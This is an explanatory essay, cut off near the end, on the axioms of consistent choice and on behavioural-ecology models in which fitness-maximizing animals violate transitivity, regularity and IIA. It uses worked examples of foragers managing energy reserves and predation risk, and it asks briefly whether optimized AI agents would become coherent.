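# When inconsistent choice is adaptive, and what that implies for optimized AI agents

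## What consistent choice requires

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose. An agent is anything that selects among options, such as a shopper, a starling at a pair of feeders or a computer program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what it does. So as long as neither changes, its choices should be consistent, and the usual test is whether one fixed ranking of the options could explain them all. Someone who chooses apples over bananas, bananas over cherries and cherries over apples fails this test, because no ranking of the fruits fits all three choices.

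*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, reviews evidence of inconsistent choices in people and a wide range of other organisms, including slime moulds. This is a puzzle for biologists because natural selection should weed out organisms that choose badly. Either these organisms are making mistakes that selection has not removed, or choosing well does not always require a fixed ranking of options. To tell which, we need to specify what a fixed ranking requires.

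### Five conditions on choice

Economists and philosophers break consistency down into separate conditions, or axioms.

- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who likes apples better than bananas and bananas better than cherries likes apples better than cherries.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the preference between two options does not depend on which other options are on offer. A diner who would take the apple over the banana does not switch to the banana because a bowl of bruised cherries arrives.
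- Regularity: adding an option to a menu never raises the share of choices that an existing option receives. If a bird takes seeds over a worm on 60% of visits, putting out stale bread as well cannot push seeds to 70%.
- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who simply cannot compare an apple with an orange violates it.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same. Someone who likes apples better than bananas would rather flip a coin for an apple or bread than for a banana or bread.

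Being unable to compare two options is easy to confuse with being indifferent between them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, distinguishes the two by making one option slightly worse. If a person is indifferent between an apple and an orange, a one-cent charge on the apple makes her prefer the orange. If she cannot compare them, she may well still be unable to after the charge is added.

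Independence is the condition people most readily break on reflection. Many would take $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, but would also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Both preferences look sensible, but together they violate independence. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of winning nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the two-in-three chance of $1 million.

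A single choice cannot show that an agent is inconsistent. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, stress that economic rationality constrains pairs of choices, and that even two choices may not be enough to reveal an inconsistency. Someone who picks one fruit from apple, banana and cherry, and then one from cherry, date and fig, cannot contradict herself, because only cherry is on both menus.

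The conditions also apply only when nothing relevant has changed between choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but her state (the condition of the chooser that affects what is best for it) was different each time. In another of the paper's examples, the available options affect the choice. A guest takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, because taking the last apple would be rude, but takes an apple when the two fruits are equally plentiful.

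Some theorists deal with such cases by restricting the conditions to menu changes that give the agent no new information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* expresses doubt that anyone can draw that line without relying on the same kind of condition again. Whether choices count as consistent also depends partly on how the options are labeled. In Berg and Gigerenzer's example, someone picks an apple over an orange on Monday and the orange over the apple on Tuesday. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are labeled "apple" and "orange", but consistent if the labels include the day, as in "apple on Monday".

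### From a ranking to a utility function

An agent that chooses by a fixed ranking satisfies both transitivity and IIA. Suppose each option has a fixed number, v(A), v(B) and so on, and the agent takes the option on the menu with the highest number. If v(A) exceeds v(B) and v(B) exceeds v(C), then v(A) exceeds v(C), so the agent's preferences are transitive. Adding C to the menu may lead the agent to take C, but it cannot reverse a preference for A over B, because v(A) and v(B) do not depend on whether C is available. No such numbers can represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since they would have to satisfy v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A).

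Such numbers give only the order of the options. To handle risk, an agent also needs to know how much better one thing is than another, and this is where the utility theorem comes in. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a result about preferences over lotteries that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and one further axiom, continuity. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other is worse. (A small enough risk of food poisoning does not put someone off a favourite restaurant.) For any agent that meets all four, there is a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the agent likes lottery X at least as well as lottery Y exactly when

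Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability that X yields outcome o. Each side is the lottery's expected utility.

Suppose a mango is the best option on offer, with a utility of 1, and a turnip is the worst, with a utility of 0. If a person finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a mango and a 40% chance of a turnip, the apple's utility is 0.6. The theorem then implies that she prefers the apple to an even chance of a mango or a turnip, which has a utility of 0.5, but would give up the apple for a 70% chance of a mango and a 30% chance of a turnip. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. She doesn't need to calculate anything, because an agent is coherent if it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function, and incoherent otherwise.

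The four axioms do not include IIA because the theorem's set-up already assumes it by starting from a single preference between A and B, regardless of what else is on the menu.

### Counting choices

Animals seldom make the same choice every time, so experimenters measure how often they choose each option. They offer an animal two options, A and B, over many trials, then offer both with a third option and compare the shares. The third option is usually a decoy, an inferior option added to see whether it changes the choice between A and B. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe two probabilistic versions of IIA that such an experiment can test, the constant-ratio rule and a weaker condition called regularity. The constant-ratio rule requires the ratio of choices between A and B to be the same with and without the third option.

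Suppose a bird choosing between seeds and a worm takes the seeds on 60 of 100 trials and the worm on 40. When stale bread is added, it takes the bread on 20 of 100 trials. The constant-ratio rule then predicts 48 choices of seeds and 32 of the worm, which keeps the ratio at three to two. If the bird instead took the seeds 56 times and the worm 24 times, it would break the rule but not regularity, because neither share went up. If it took the seeds 66 times, the worm 24 times and the bread 10 times, it would break both, because the share for seeds rose from 60% to 66%.

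The constant-ratio rule can fail simply because some options are similar. If green apples are added to a choice between red apples and oranges, they will draw most of their takers from the red apples. This doesn't violate regularity. Regularity holds even when a chooser's ranking changes at random from trial to trial, as long as the menu doesn't affect which ranking occurs, because any ranking that puts seeds first among three foods also puts them first among two. Such random changes therefore can't explain why a bird would take *more* seeds once the bread is added.

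Cycles in a chooser's overall choices are weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than they look, because they can arise even when every choice follows a transitive ranking. For example, a chooser that follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each will take A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on two thirds of trials.

### The money pump

The utility theorem describes agents that satisfy its axioms, but it doesn't give a reason to satisfy them. The best-known reason is that agents who violate the axioms can lose money and get nothing in return, which Gustafsson illustrates with the example of a coffee drinker.

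Suppose someone cannot taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes in her cup, and prefers less sugar when she cannot taste a difference. She then prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If she starts with one lump and a trader charges ten cents a swap, she will pay to exchange one lump for three, then three for two, then two for one. She ends up with the cup she started with and thirty cents less, and the trader can begin again. This series of trades is called a money pump because each trade is acceptable to the agent, but together they leave it worse off by its own preferences.

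The simple version fails if the drinker knows all the offers in advance, because she can reason backward from the last one. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and thirty cents less than she started with. She would rather keep the three-lump cup, so she stops after the first swap, having paid ten cents for a cup she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The trader first offers to leave for ten cents. If she refuses, the trader will offer the two-lump cup for her one-lump cup at no charge, and if she refuses that, the three-lump cup. She knows she would accept the last offer, since she prefers three lumps to one. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. So her first choice is between one lump minus ten cents and two lumps.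 She pays if her preference for one lump over two is worth ten cents to her. She could have kept her cup for free by refusing all three offers, but she pays because she foresees that she would trade it away.

Gustafsson builds further money pumps against violations of completeness and independence, but finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. All of them assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last, and none requires that anyone ever meet such a trader. On this view, preferences are irrational if they lead to a sure loss in even one *possible* situation, and Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. That may be a fair standard in philosophy, but it is a poor guide to what evolution will produce, because the number of descendants a starling leaves depends on how often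 the bad offers actually come and on what else the same preferences gain it.

### Fitness without consistency

Alex Kacelnik, the Oxford zoologist who co-wrote the 2004 starling paper, has distinguished three meanings of "rational" behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean that the behaviour results from sound reasoning. Economists mean that the choices are consistent, however the agent arrived at them. Biologists mean that the behaviour maximizes fitness, roughly the agent's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Starlings can't report their reasoning, so the argument about animals is mostly about consistency and fitness.

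An animal's choices can easily be consistent without serving its fitness. A bird that always preferred the emptier feeder would satisfy every axiom, but it would starve. Berg and Gigerenzer cite a real example from Kacelnik and co-authors, in which female ruffs (a species of wading bird) are worse off when they conform to the constant-ratio rule.

Fitness without consistency is more surprising. Kacelnik's group points to animals that occasionally take the poorer of two options to find out whether it has improved. Suppose one feeder gives five seeds a visit and another gives three, and a bird has 100 visits to make. If it always uses the better feeder, it gets 500 seeds. If it checks the other feeder on every tenth visit, it gets 480. But if the poorer feeder goes up to seven seeds after visit 50, the bird that never checks still gets 500, while the bird that checks discovers the change on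 visit 60, switches feeders, and finishes with 564, even if it keeps checking the other feeder every tenth visit. With these numbers, checking yields more seeds on average whenever the chance of such an improvement is above about 24%. Yet an observer recording single visits would see the bird choose five seeds over three on one visit and three over five on the next.

Berg and Gigerenzer add a case in which the scarce resource is time. A shopper with a thick catalogue looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. Rearranging the pages may lead her to pick *b* instead of *a*, even though the catalogue contains both each time. If reading the middle pages takes long enough, she does as well overall as someone who reads everything.

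They conclude that the axioms are a poor standard for judging behaviour and that biologists should stop measuring deviations from them. They also point out an apparent contradiction in Kacelnik's account. Kacelnik defines biological rationality as "consistent fitness maximization", which makes every biologically rational animal economically rational by definition and so seems to rule out a well-adapted animal that breaks the axioms.

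### Items and policies

What consistency requires depends on what the animal is supposed to be choosing. Fawcett and colleagues point out that the axioms apply to one-off choices, and that a one-off choice may be between whole decision rules for a lifetime. Such a rule is called a policy, and it specifies what to choose in every situation the agent may meet. Experimenters instead observe a series of small choices generated by a single policy.

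The checking bird is consistent about policies, even though its choices on individual visits are inconsistent. "Check every tenth visit" has a higher expected yield than "never check" if improvements are common enough, and expected yields are numbers, so they can rank any set of policies without a cycle. Kacelnik's definition is therefore compatible with the examples if "consistent" refers to policies, since the examples concern items. Berg and Gigerenzer are right that item-by-item consistency doesn't measure how well an animal is doing, but that isn't a reason to drop the axioms altogether.

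We can predict very little about an animal's next meal from the fact that it ranks its policies consistently, unless we also know what the policy maximizes and in what sort of environment. Biologists have therefore had to build models that specify both. In some of these models, the best policy for a forager avoiding both starvation and predators violates transitivity or regularity from one meal to the next.

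Training adjusts an AI agent's whole policy to raise its score, so consistency between individual choices matters only to the extent that it affects the score. Some writers on AI safety nevertheless expect advanced systems to be coherent, because they think incoherent agents give up value needlessly. Others reject this inference, as in the critique *There are no coherence theorems*. If selection for performance can produce animals that choose inconsistently, should we expect optimizing AI agents to remove inconsistency?

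## A forager with energy reserves: unchosen options as insurance

A small bird in winter can starve if it eats too little, but the places with the most food are often in the open, where hawks hunt. The danger worth accepting for a meal depends on how much fat the bird is carrying, so no feeding site is always best. Biologists therefore treat the bird's energy reserves as its state and calculate the policy that gives it the best chance of surviving.

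That policy can be inconsistent even if the bird has the same reserves each time it chooses, because its reserves will change later and it may then have to fall back on the options it has now.

### Working backward from the end of winter

McNamara and Houston, who model animal decisions at the University of Bristol, use a simple rule for how reserves change. In each unit of time, an animal that takes option i gains one unit of energy with probability p_i, loses one unit with probability q_i, and otherwise its reserves stay the same. Its average gain is p_i − q_i, and the variance is p_i + q_i − (p_i − q_i)².

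The variance matters because the option with the best average isn't always the one that keeps the animal alive. Suppose a bird has one unit of energy at dusk and needs two to last the night. An option that never changes its reserves will kill it. A coin flip between gaining and losing a unit has the same average change, zero, but saves the bird half the time. If the bird already has two units, it should avoid the coin flip.

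Now suppose that winter ends in two days and that a bird can visit one of three sites each day. Its reserves go up by one unit if it finds food and down by one if it doesn't, and it dies if they reach zero. (The risk from hawks is far higher than a real bird would face, which keeps the example short.)

| Site | Chance that a hawk kills the bird | Chance of finding food if it escapes the hawk |
|---|---|---|
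| Hedge (A) | 0% | 25% |
| Orchard (B) | 20% | 50% |
| Open field (C) | 25% | 80% |

On the last day of winter, a bird with one unit of energy left has to find food or die. At the field it has a 75% chance of escaping the hawk and then an 80% chance of finding food, so it survives 60% of the time. Its chance of surviving is 40% at the orchard and 25% at the hedge, so it should go to the field. A bird with two or more units can't starve before winter ends, so it should go to the hedge, where it is certain to survive.

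The day before, a bird with two units will wake up the next morning with three if it finds food and one if it doesn't. We already know what those are worth: 100% and 60%. So its chances of surviving the winter are

- hedge: 25% × 100% + 75% × 60% = 70%
- orchard: 80% × (50% × 100% + 50% × 60%) = 64%
- field: 75% × (80% × 100% + 20% × 60%) = 69%

and it should choose the hedge.

This method is state-dependent dynamic programming. If V_t(x) is the chance of surviving from day t with reserves x, and m_i is the chance that a predator kills an animal that takes option i, then

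V_t(x) = max over i of (1 − m_i) · [p_i · V_{t+1}(x+1) + q_i · V_{t+1}(x−1) + (1 − p_i − q_i) · V_{t+1}(x)],

with V_t(0) = 0 because an animal with no reserves is dead. A computer fills in the values for the last day, uses them to find the best choices for the day before, and continues back to the start of winter. The result is a complete policy for the winter. The same method works with more than one state, such as body fat and the amount of food a bird has hidden.

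### Why an avoided option can change the choice

If the field is closed on both days, a bird that is down to one unit on the last day now has to rely on the orchard, where its chance of survival is only 40%. A bird with two units on the first day has a 55% chance of surviving if it goes to the hedge and 56% if it goes to the orchard, so it should go to the orchard.

Opening the field therefore makes the bird switch from the orchard to the hedge, even though it doesn't go to the field that day. Among birds with two units, the hedge's share of choices rises from zero to 100% when a third option appears, which is the largest possible violation of regularity.

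The field acts as insurance for a bird that chooses the hedge. A bird at the hedge usually finds nothing, so it will probably be close to starving tomorrow, and the hedge is a good choice only if the bird then has a good way to recover. If e is the chance of surviving the last day with one unit, the bird's chance of survival is 25% + 75% × e at the hedge and 40% + 40% × e at the orchard. The hedge is better when e is above about 43%. The orchard alone would make e 40%, just below that threshold, while the field raises it to 60%.

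Pete Trimmer, another Bristol modeller, demonstrated the effect in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* (2013). At intermediate reserves, the animal in his model takes B when only A and B are available but takes A when C is available too. C is dangerous but yields a lot of food, so the animal can rely on it in an emergency. Howes and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, describe the animal as a hunter choosing which herd of prey to attack. They conclude from Trimmer's work that a violation of regularity isn't evidence that an animal chooses badly, because even an option it never takes can be relevant to its decision.

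The effect requires C to be dangerous enough that the animal normally avoids it, but not so dangerous that it is useless in an emergency. In the example, the chance of a hawk killing the bird at the field has to be between about 23% and 46%. A bird with two units goes straight to the field if the risk is lower than that, and stays with the orchard if it is higher. Reserves also have to be intermediate. A bird with one unit on the first day is already in an emergency and goes to the field at once, while a bird with three can't starve in two days and goes to the hedge whether or not the field is open.

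The bird also has to be able to count on the field being open tomorrow. However, when Trimmer let options disappear in a second model, he found that this can widen the range of conditions in which the best policy violates regularity. Options that may disappear are less useful as insurance, but an animal without C also has to rely on a fallback that may disappear.

For example, suppose the orchard has a 30% risk of death and a 60% chance of food, and the field has a 40% risk of death and an 80% chance of food. If both sites are sure to stay open, the orchard is a good enough fallback by itself. A bird with two units goes to the hedge whether or not the field is an option, so it doesn't violate regularity.

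Suppose the hedge is always open, but the orchard and the field each have a 50% chance of staying open overnight, and a closed site doesn't reopen. If the orchard is the only fallback, the bird's chance of surviving an emergency falls from 42% to 33.5%, and it should go to the orchard today while it still can. If the field is open too, the bird has two possible fallbacks for tomorrow, so its chance of surviving an emergency is about 41%, and the hedge is the best choice again. The violation appears only because the options are unreliable.

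Unreliability can also remove a violation of regularity. With the original numbers, a 10% chance of losing each of the two riskier sites overnight is enough to make the bird choose the field today instead of the hedge. The orchard then loses its visitors to the newly opened site, which regularity allows.

### Cycles between pairs of options

Transitivity can fail for similar reasons. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer considered three environments that each offer an animal two of three options. They worked out the best choice at each level of reserves and found that the level at which the animal switches options differs between environments. Over a range of reserves, its choices form a cycle.

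The winter bird can produce the same pattern. Suppose only two of its original three sites are open, the same two on both days. With two days left, its best choices and chances of survival are as follows.

| Open sites | One unit | Two units | Three or more units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and orchard | Orchard (40%) | Orchard (56%) | Hedge (100%) |
| Hedge and field | Field (60%) | Hedge (70%) | Hedge (100%) |
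| Orchard and field | Field (48%) | Field (57%) | Orchard (64%) |

A bird with one unit ranks the field above the orchard and the orchard above the hedge, because it needs food at almost any risk. With three or more units, it ranks them in the opposite order, because it can't starve. Both rankings are transitive. But a bird with two units chooses the orchard over the hedge, the hedge over the field, and the field over the orchard.

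Each of these choices makes sense by itself. When only the hedge and the orchard are open, the bird has no good way to recover from an emergency, so it goes to the orchard to avoid one. When the hedge and the field are open, it can stay safe in the hedge today and use the field tomorrow if it has to. When the hedge is closed, the orchard and the field are both dangerous, so the bird chooses the field, which offers a much better chance of food for only a little more risk.

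More generally, suppose that in each pair the animal takes the more dangerous option when its reserves are below some switching point and the safer one when they are above it. Its choices form a cycle only if the switching point for the safest and most dangerous options lies below both of the others or above both. The cycle then occurs when reserves are between that point and the nearer of the other two. The bird switches between hedge and field at between one and two units, and in the other two pairs at between two and three, so its choices form a cycle at two units.

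The bird is in the same state for all three choices, unlike the diner whose appetite changes over the evening, but the menu it will face tomorrow differs. If all three sites were going to be open tomorrow regardless of which are open today, a bird with two units would have a 70% chance of survival at the hedge, 69% at the field and 64% at the orchard. These chances wouldn't depend on today's menu, so the bird could follow one ranking.

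The insurance argument works only if today's options help predict tomorrow's and the animal's reserves change enough that it may want a different option later. Violations can also arise without any change in the animal's state. *Natural selection can favor 'irrational' behavior* (2014), a University of Bristol press release, describes one that depends on how long each option takes. Huneman and Martens (2017) argue in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that many adaptive violations disappear once the choices are redescribed, and here one could count tomorrow's menu as part of each option.

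When an experimenter changes the options at random from trial to trial, the current options don't predict future ones. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals in such tests may respond as if they did, because that was true where their decision rules evolved. The animal would then still violate the axioms, but would no longer gain anything by doing so. For example, if all three sites were sure to be open tomorrow, a bird that chose the orchard over the hedge would cut its chance of survival from 70% to 64%.

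In the example, a transitive bird would have to make the wrong choice in at least one of the three pairs, but this would reduce its chance of survival by only one percentage point. Fawcett and colleagues mention, as one possible reason why selection leaves bad decisions in place, that they do negligible harm. A cycle with a negligible benefit might fail to evolve for the same reason. The case for violating regularity is stronger, because a bird that kept choosing the orchard over the hedge after the field opened would reduce its chance of survival by six percentage points.

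Houston, McNamara and Steer discussed apparently bad decisions more broadly in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007). One of their explanations is that a rule that works well where it evolved can do badly in a laboratory. Another is that researchers may misjudge what is optimal because they have left out something that matters to the animal. A researcher who recorded only the winter bird's reserves and the sites open that day would make this mistake.

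### Can inconsistency pay when the menu is unpredictable?

Waksberg, Smith and Burd (2009), in *Can irrational behaviour maximise fitness?*, reported a result that seems to go further. In their model, an animal chooses repeatedly among options that fluctuate at random, so it can't be sure what it will be offered next. They compared economically rational strategies with one based on trade-off contrasts, which psychologists had proposed to explain people's inconsistent choices.

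Under trade-off contrasts, an option looks better when the other options offer a worse exchange between two things the chooser wants. Suppose one flower has two more drops of nectar than another but takes an extra minute to reach. That minute looks more worthwhile if a third flower takes two extra minutes to reach and has only one extra drop. The third flower can therefore change the choice between the first two, even if the animal would never visit it.

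Waksberg and colleagues found that inconsistent strategies had higher fitness than economically rational ones under at least some of the conditions they modelled. The fitness differences were about as large as the differences in selection that biologists measure in nature. If that is right, inconsistent choice can be worthwhile without autocorrelation (the tendency of conditions now to resemble conditions shortly before and after). The insurance argument can't explain this, because when menus are random, today's options don't help predict which fallback will be available tomorrow.

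The reply is that the comparison left out an important kind of rule, one that chooses according to current reserves. A strategy can beat every other strategy in a particular set without being optimal, and it is easy to construct a case in which a strange rule wins only because the sensible one is missing.

Suppose the hedge and the field are open every day, with their original risks and yields. A frozen pond, which has no food and is as dangerous as the field, is open at random on two days out of three. A bird has two units of energy and two days to survive, but it can't tell how hungry it is or how much of the winter is left.

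| Rule | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Always go to the hedge | 44% |
| Always go to the field | 54% |
| Go to the field if the pond is open, otherwise to the hedge | 57% |
| Go to the field with one unit, otherwise to the hedge | 70% |

The pond rule violates regularity, since opening the pond, a useless site, raises the field's share of visits from zero to 100%. Yet the rule does better than any fixed ranking of the three sites, and rankings that put the pond first do worst. A bird that can't sense its reserves does better by mixing the hedge and the field than by always using one of them. Whether the pond is open serves as a coin flip between the two, which the bird no longer needs once it can respond to its reserves.

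More generally, if tomorrow's menu doesn't depend on today's, then at any given level of reserves each option has the same value whatever else is available, and the best policy follows a fixed ranking. Waksberg and colleagues' result can therefore be correct for the strategies they compared without showing that the best policy is inconsistent. It would apply to an animal that can't adjust its choices to its reserves, but most animals can at least tell when they are hungry.

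## Options that carry news about the future

The winter bird is inconsistent because its reserves change and it may need a fallback when they run low. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed that the best policy can violate both transitivity and IIA even for a forager that has no reserves to manage and aims only to collect food as fast as possible.

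### What a minute costs

The forager in the model eats one item at a time. Each type of food has an energy content, a handling time (how long the forager is busy with it), a probability of appearing when it is absent and a probability of vanishing when it is present. These numbers determine which item the forager should take from each menu to maximize its long-term rate of energy gain. For some values, according to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, the best policy takes B over A, C over B, and A over C. For others, it violates IIA.

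According to a University of Bristol summary of the work, these results require that the current options indicate what will be available soon and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

Handling time matters because a forager that is busy eating can't look for anything better. The background rate is the average gain per unit of time available elsewhere, so it is also what each minute spent on an item costs. If an item contains e units of energy and takes h minutes to handle, and the background rate is g, the item is worth

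e − g · h.

A high background rate lowers the value of slow items the most. If all items took equally long, it would lower their values by the same amount and their order would never change. If the menu didn't help predict the next few minutes, g would be the same for every menu and, as with the winter bird, one ranking would be enough.

An example with invented numbers, simpler than the model in the paper, shows how the two premises combine. Food A contains 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to handle, B contains 4 and takes 2, and C contains 2 and takes 1. Habitats last a long time and are either rich, with a background rate of 1 unit a minute, or poor, with a rate of 0.5. C is always present in rich habitats and never in poor ones, so a forager can tell which kind of habitat it is in by looking for C.

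| Menu | Habitat | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Poor | 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 | | A |
| B and C | Rich | | 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 | B |
| A and C | Rich | 10 − 1 × 10 = 0 | | 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 | C |
| A, B and C | Rich | 10 − 1 × 10 = 0 | 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 × 1 = 1 | B |

The forager's choices form a cycle: it takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also violate IIA and regularity, because adding C to a menu of A and B makes the forager switch from A to B, even though it doesn't eat C. Without C, the forager has little better to do with the next ten minutes than spend them on A, but when C is present, those ten minutes are worth as much as A itself.

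At any single background rate, the three foods have a transitive order. A is better than B when the rate is below 0.75, and better than C when the rate is below about 0.89. The cycle therefore requires a rate below 0.75 when C is absent and above about 0.89 when C is present. It wouldn't occur if habitats differed only slightly, or if they changed so fast that C's presence now was little help in predicting the next ten minutes.

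The forager could achieve the assumed rates. Suppose that in the poor habitat it finds A and B together after every 10 minutes of searching. Taking A brings in 10 units every 20 minutes, or 0.5 a minute, while taking B would bring in 4 units every 12 minutes, or 0.33 a minute. In the rich habitat, suppose each search takes 100 seconds and the three menus that include C are equally common. The forager then gets 1 unit a minute by making the choices in the table.

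With these numbers, a forager that followed one ranking everywhere would lose some of its intake. If it ranked B above A, it would lose a third of its intake in the poor habitat. If it ranked A above B, it could avoid eating A in the rich habitat only by ranking C above both, and then it would eat C when it could have had B. Its best single ranking would put A first and B second, which would reduce its intake in the rich habitat by 11%.

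The same reasoning applies to anyone who does one job at a time. The Bristol summary describes a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house before starting on the next. House B may be the better purchase if only A and B are for sale, but A may be better when C is also on the market, because houses take different amounts of time to renovate. Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Sydney who has found violations of IIA in a slime mould, told BioEd Online that a forager is really choosing whether to spend time on an item or keep looking.

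McNamara had foreseen that inferior options could affect choices and found the intransitivity more exciting. But as *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out, the model produces violations of independence only when options may be unavailable in the future. That is normal for wild animals, although the economist Herb Gintis objected, in remarks relayed by the Santa Fe Institute, that in such cases there are really more than three options.

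### Gambling in good and bad conditions

If today's options indicate tomorrow's conditions, they should also affect how much risk an animal takes. People's attitudes to risk follow a pattern that economists have found hard to explain. When offered a choice between a gamble and a sure amount equal to the gamble's average outcome, people typically choose as follows.

| | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome |
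|---|---|---|
| Gain | Take the sure gain | Gamble |
| Loss | Gamble | Accept the sure loss |

This is the fourfold pattern. The right-hand column includes people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance, paying to take one risk and to avoid another. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, accounts for the pattern by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The theory describes the choices but doesn't explain why anyone would benefit from weighting probabilities this way.

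Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues, in *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, looked for circumstances in which the pattern would be adaptive. In their model, a forager's reserves change each period by +8 units if conditions are very good, +2 if moderately good, −2 if moderately bad and −8 if very bad. Between periods, conditions switch to each of the other three kinds with probability E, so they stay the same with probability 1 − 3E. The forager starves if its reserves reach zero. If they reach an upper threshold, it reproduces, which uses energy, and then carries on. It can also die of other causes at any time.

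For each level of reserves and each kind of conditions, Mallpress and colleagues calculated how many offspring the forager could expect in the rest of its life. They then worked out whether it should swap a single period's usual gain or loss for a gamble with the same average. The results below are for a forager with 50 units of reserves, when E is 5% and the gamble is over 30 units.

| Conditions | Sure change | Gamble | Better choice |
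|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | +8 | 27% chance of +30 | Sure change |
| Moderately good | +2 | 7% chance of +30 | Gamble |
| Moderately bad | −2 | 7% chance of −30 | Sure change |
| Very bad | −8 | 27% chance of −30 | Gamble |

This is the fourfold pattern, though a "likely" outcome here has only a 27% chance of happening. The model also reproduces an older version of the pattern, described by the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952, that depends on the size of the stakes. In this version, the chance of winning or losing is fixed at 20%, and the stakes are 40 units in extreme conditions and 10 in moderate ones. The forager should gamble when facing a small gain or a large loss, and refuse to gamble when facing a large gain or a small loss.

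Rough arithmetic shows why losses work this way. When E is 5%, conditions last for 6.7 periods on average. A forager that accepts the sure loss every period of a very bad spell would lose about 53 units, which is more than it has, so it would probably starve. That makes a 73% chance of losing nothing this period attractive. In a moderately bad spell it would lose only about 13 units, which it can survive, and the main danger is a sudden loss of 30. Similar reasoning probably applies to gains, with reproduction in place of starvation. A very good spell is likely to bring the forager close to the threshold anyway, but in a moderately good one it needs some luck.

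The forager is coherent because it always maximizes its expected number of offspring. But a researcher who recorded only energy couldn't explain its choices with one utility function. Over most levels of reserves, each extra unit of energy is worth less than the one before when conditions are very good or moderately bad, so the forager is cautious. In the other two kinds of conditions, each extra unit is worth more than the one before, so it gambles.

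The pattern depends on autocorrelation. It starts to break down when E is above 10%, which means conditions last little more than three periods. It disappears as E approaches 25%, where current conditions don't help predict the next period's. If E is below 0.02%, conditions change so rarely that a forager in a bad spell will almost certainly die before it ends and one in a good spell will reproduce many times, so one gamble hardly matters. The pattern holds for a wide range of values between these extremes, but it fails when the forager is very close to starving or reproducing, since a single gamble could then cause either one.

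Mallpress and colleagues have shown that the fourfold pattern can be adaptive, but not that this is why people have it. The offer of a lottery ticket doesn't indicate that times are good, so to apply the model to a person choosing between gambles in a laboratory, we have to suppose, as with animals offered random menus, that people respond to an offer as if it reflected their general circumstances. Experimenters could test this explanation, because the model predicts that attitudes to risk depend on the chooser's current state and recent experience.

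Competition, like autocorrelation, may give rise to such attitudes. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* describes a model of competing populations in which risky preferences may become competitive as selection pressure increases. A strategy that is best for an agent on its own may not be best when many others compete for the same resources.

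### Waiting for a larger reward

The value of an animal's time also determines how long it should wait for food. Animals offered a small reward soon or a larger one later often take the small one, even when waiting would bring them more in the long run. Psychologists call this impulsive. Economists judge how much patience is reasonable by exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson derived in 1937 from the requirement that preferences be consistent over time. A reward loses the same fraction of its value with each minute of delay, so if it loses half in the first five minutes, it is down to a quarter after ten.

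A hyperbolic curve fits the choices of animals and people better than an exponential one. On this curve, a reward R after a delay D is worth R / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience, and each further minute of delay matters less than the one before. Hyperbolic discounting allows preferences to reverse. Pigeons, rats and people may take the smaller, sooner reward when both rewards are close, but the larger, later one when the experimenter adds the same delay to both. Exponential discounting rules this out, which is one reason many researchers have regarded the behaviour as irrational.

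Fawcett, McNamara and Houston, in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, asked what a forager should do if natural selection favours whichever choice yields the most food by some final time. While it waits, a competitor or a predator may interrupt it at a constant rate α, so its chance of collecting the reward is e^(−αD). It also gives up the food it could have found elsewhere at a rate γ. The best option is the one with the highest value of

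R · e^(−αD) − γD.

With no risk of interruption, this formula is the same as the one for foods A, B and C. Its implications for patience depend on where γ comes from.

| Situation | What the forager should maximize | Effect of adding the same delay to both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A single choice, with no food elsewhere | R · e^(−αD) | No reversal |
| A single choice, with food elsewhere and some risk of interruption | R · e^(−αD) − γD | Can switch to the smaller, sooner reward |
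| The same choice over and over | R · e^(−αD) / D | Can switch to the larger, later reward |

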